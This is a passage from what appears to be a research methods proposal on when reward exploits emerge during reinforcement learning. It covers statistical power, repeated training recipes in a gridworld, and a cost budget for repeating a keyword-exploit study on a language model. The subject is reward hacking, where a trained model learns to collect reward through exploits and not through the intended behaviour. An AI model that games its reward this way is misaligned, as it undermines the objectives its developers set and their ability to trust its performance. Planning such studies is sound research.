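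It also helps to calculate beforehand how decisive the result can be. Lyu and colleagues' test of whether higher doses of planted examples led to more exploitation gave a p-value of 0.056. Because all the onsets in that test came from only four patterns, even a perfect result could not have given a p-value below 0.017. In the keypad study, 24 onsets in 30 runs against 12 in 30 would give a p-value of 0.003.

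The experimenter should repeat the plain and mixed runs with one setting changed, because a single training recipe can give unusual results. In the cheese-finding gridworld of Elliott and colleagues, the agent went through a stage of heading for the corner under most recipes. When they raised the discount factor, which makes delayed rewards count for more, to 0.99 and put the cheese in random places in at least 60% of episodes, the agent skipped that stage in every run.

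### A budget for a language model

The keypad study should need only an ordinary computer. Cost matters more when repeating it with a language model, and Prime Intellect's keyword environment would be a cheap choice for that. The exploits would be two words that initially appear in about 0.2% of responses and one that initially appears in about 2%.

The study has to replace prior volume with exploit density, the share of noisy copies of the pretrained model in which the word becomes common. The experimenter can use the same copies to measure density for every word in the vocabulary, then search for two words with equal initial probability and very different densities. If no such pair exists, density is probably just another measure of initial probability, and the study can't separate the two causes in that model.

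The closed and unrewarded arms are the same here because a keyword doesn't make a response wrong, so removing its bonus leaves it neither rewarded nor penalised. That leaves five sets of 30 runs. A run costs $0.64 and produces 12,800 responses, so the sampling cost in the table is $0.00005 per response.

| Measurement | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 100,000 responses | $5 |
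| Exploit density | 200 responses from each of 1,000 noisy copies | $10 |
| Pilots | 30 runs | $19 |
| Reach frequency | 150 runs | $96 |
| Local breadth, by the noise test | 40,000 responses from each of 20 models | $40 |
| Total | | $170 |

Lyu and colleagues divided their 242 GPU-hours in a similar way, with about 175 for the main runs and 25 for pilots.

Local breadth is the measurement to drop first. It costs more than initial probability, density and the pilots combined, and none of the readings in the results table depends on it. Without it, the study cannot test the claim that a small change to the weights would destroy an exploit. Of the breadth measurements, the LLC should go before the noise test, because a single LLC estimate at the gridworld's settings would cost about $7,200.

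Breadth cannot replace density, because it describes the space around a solution that training has already reached. Density measures how often noise around the pretrained weights produces the exploit, so a broad solution far from those weights could have a density close to zero.

If money is still short, dropping the thirty-word arm next would save $19 but give up the test of whether narrow exploits add up. Cutting the three single-word sweeps from 30 seeds to 10 would save $38 but leave too few runs to compare the words reliably. It would be better to drop the word with the higher density, which would save $19 on its runs and $10 on the noisy copies, and test only whether initial probability matters.
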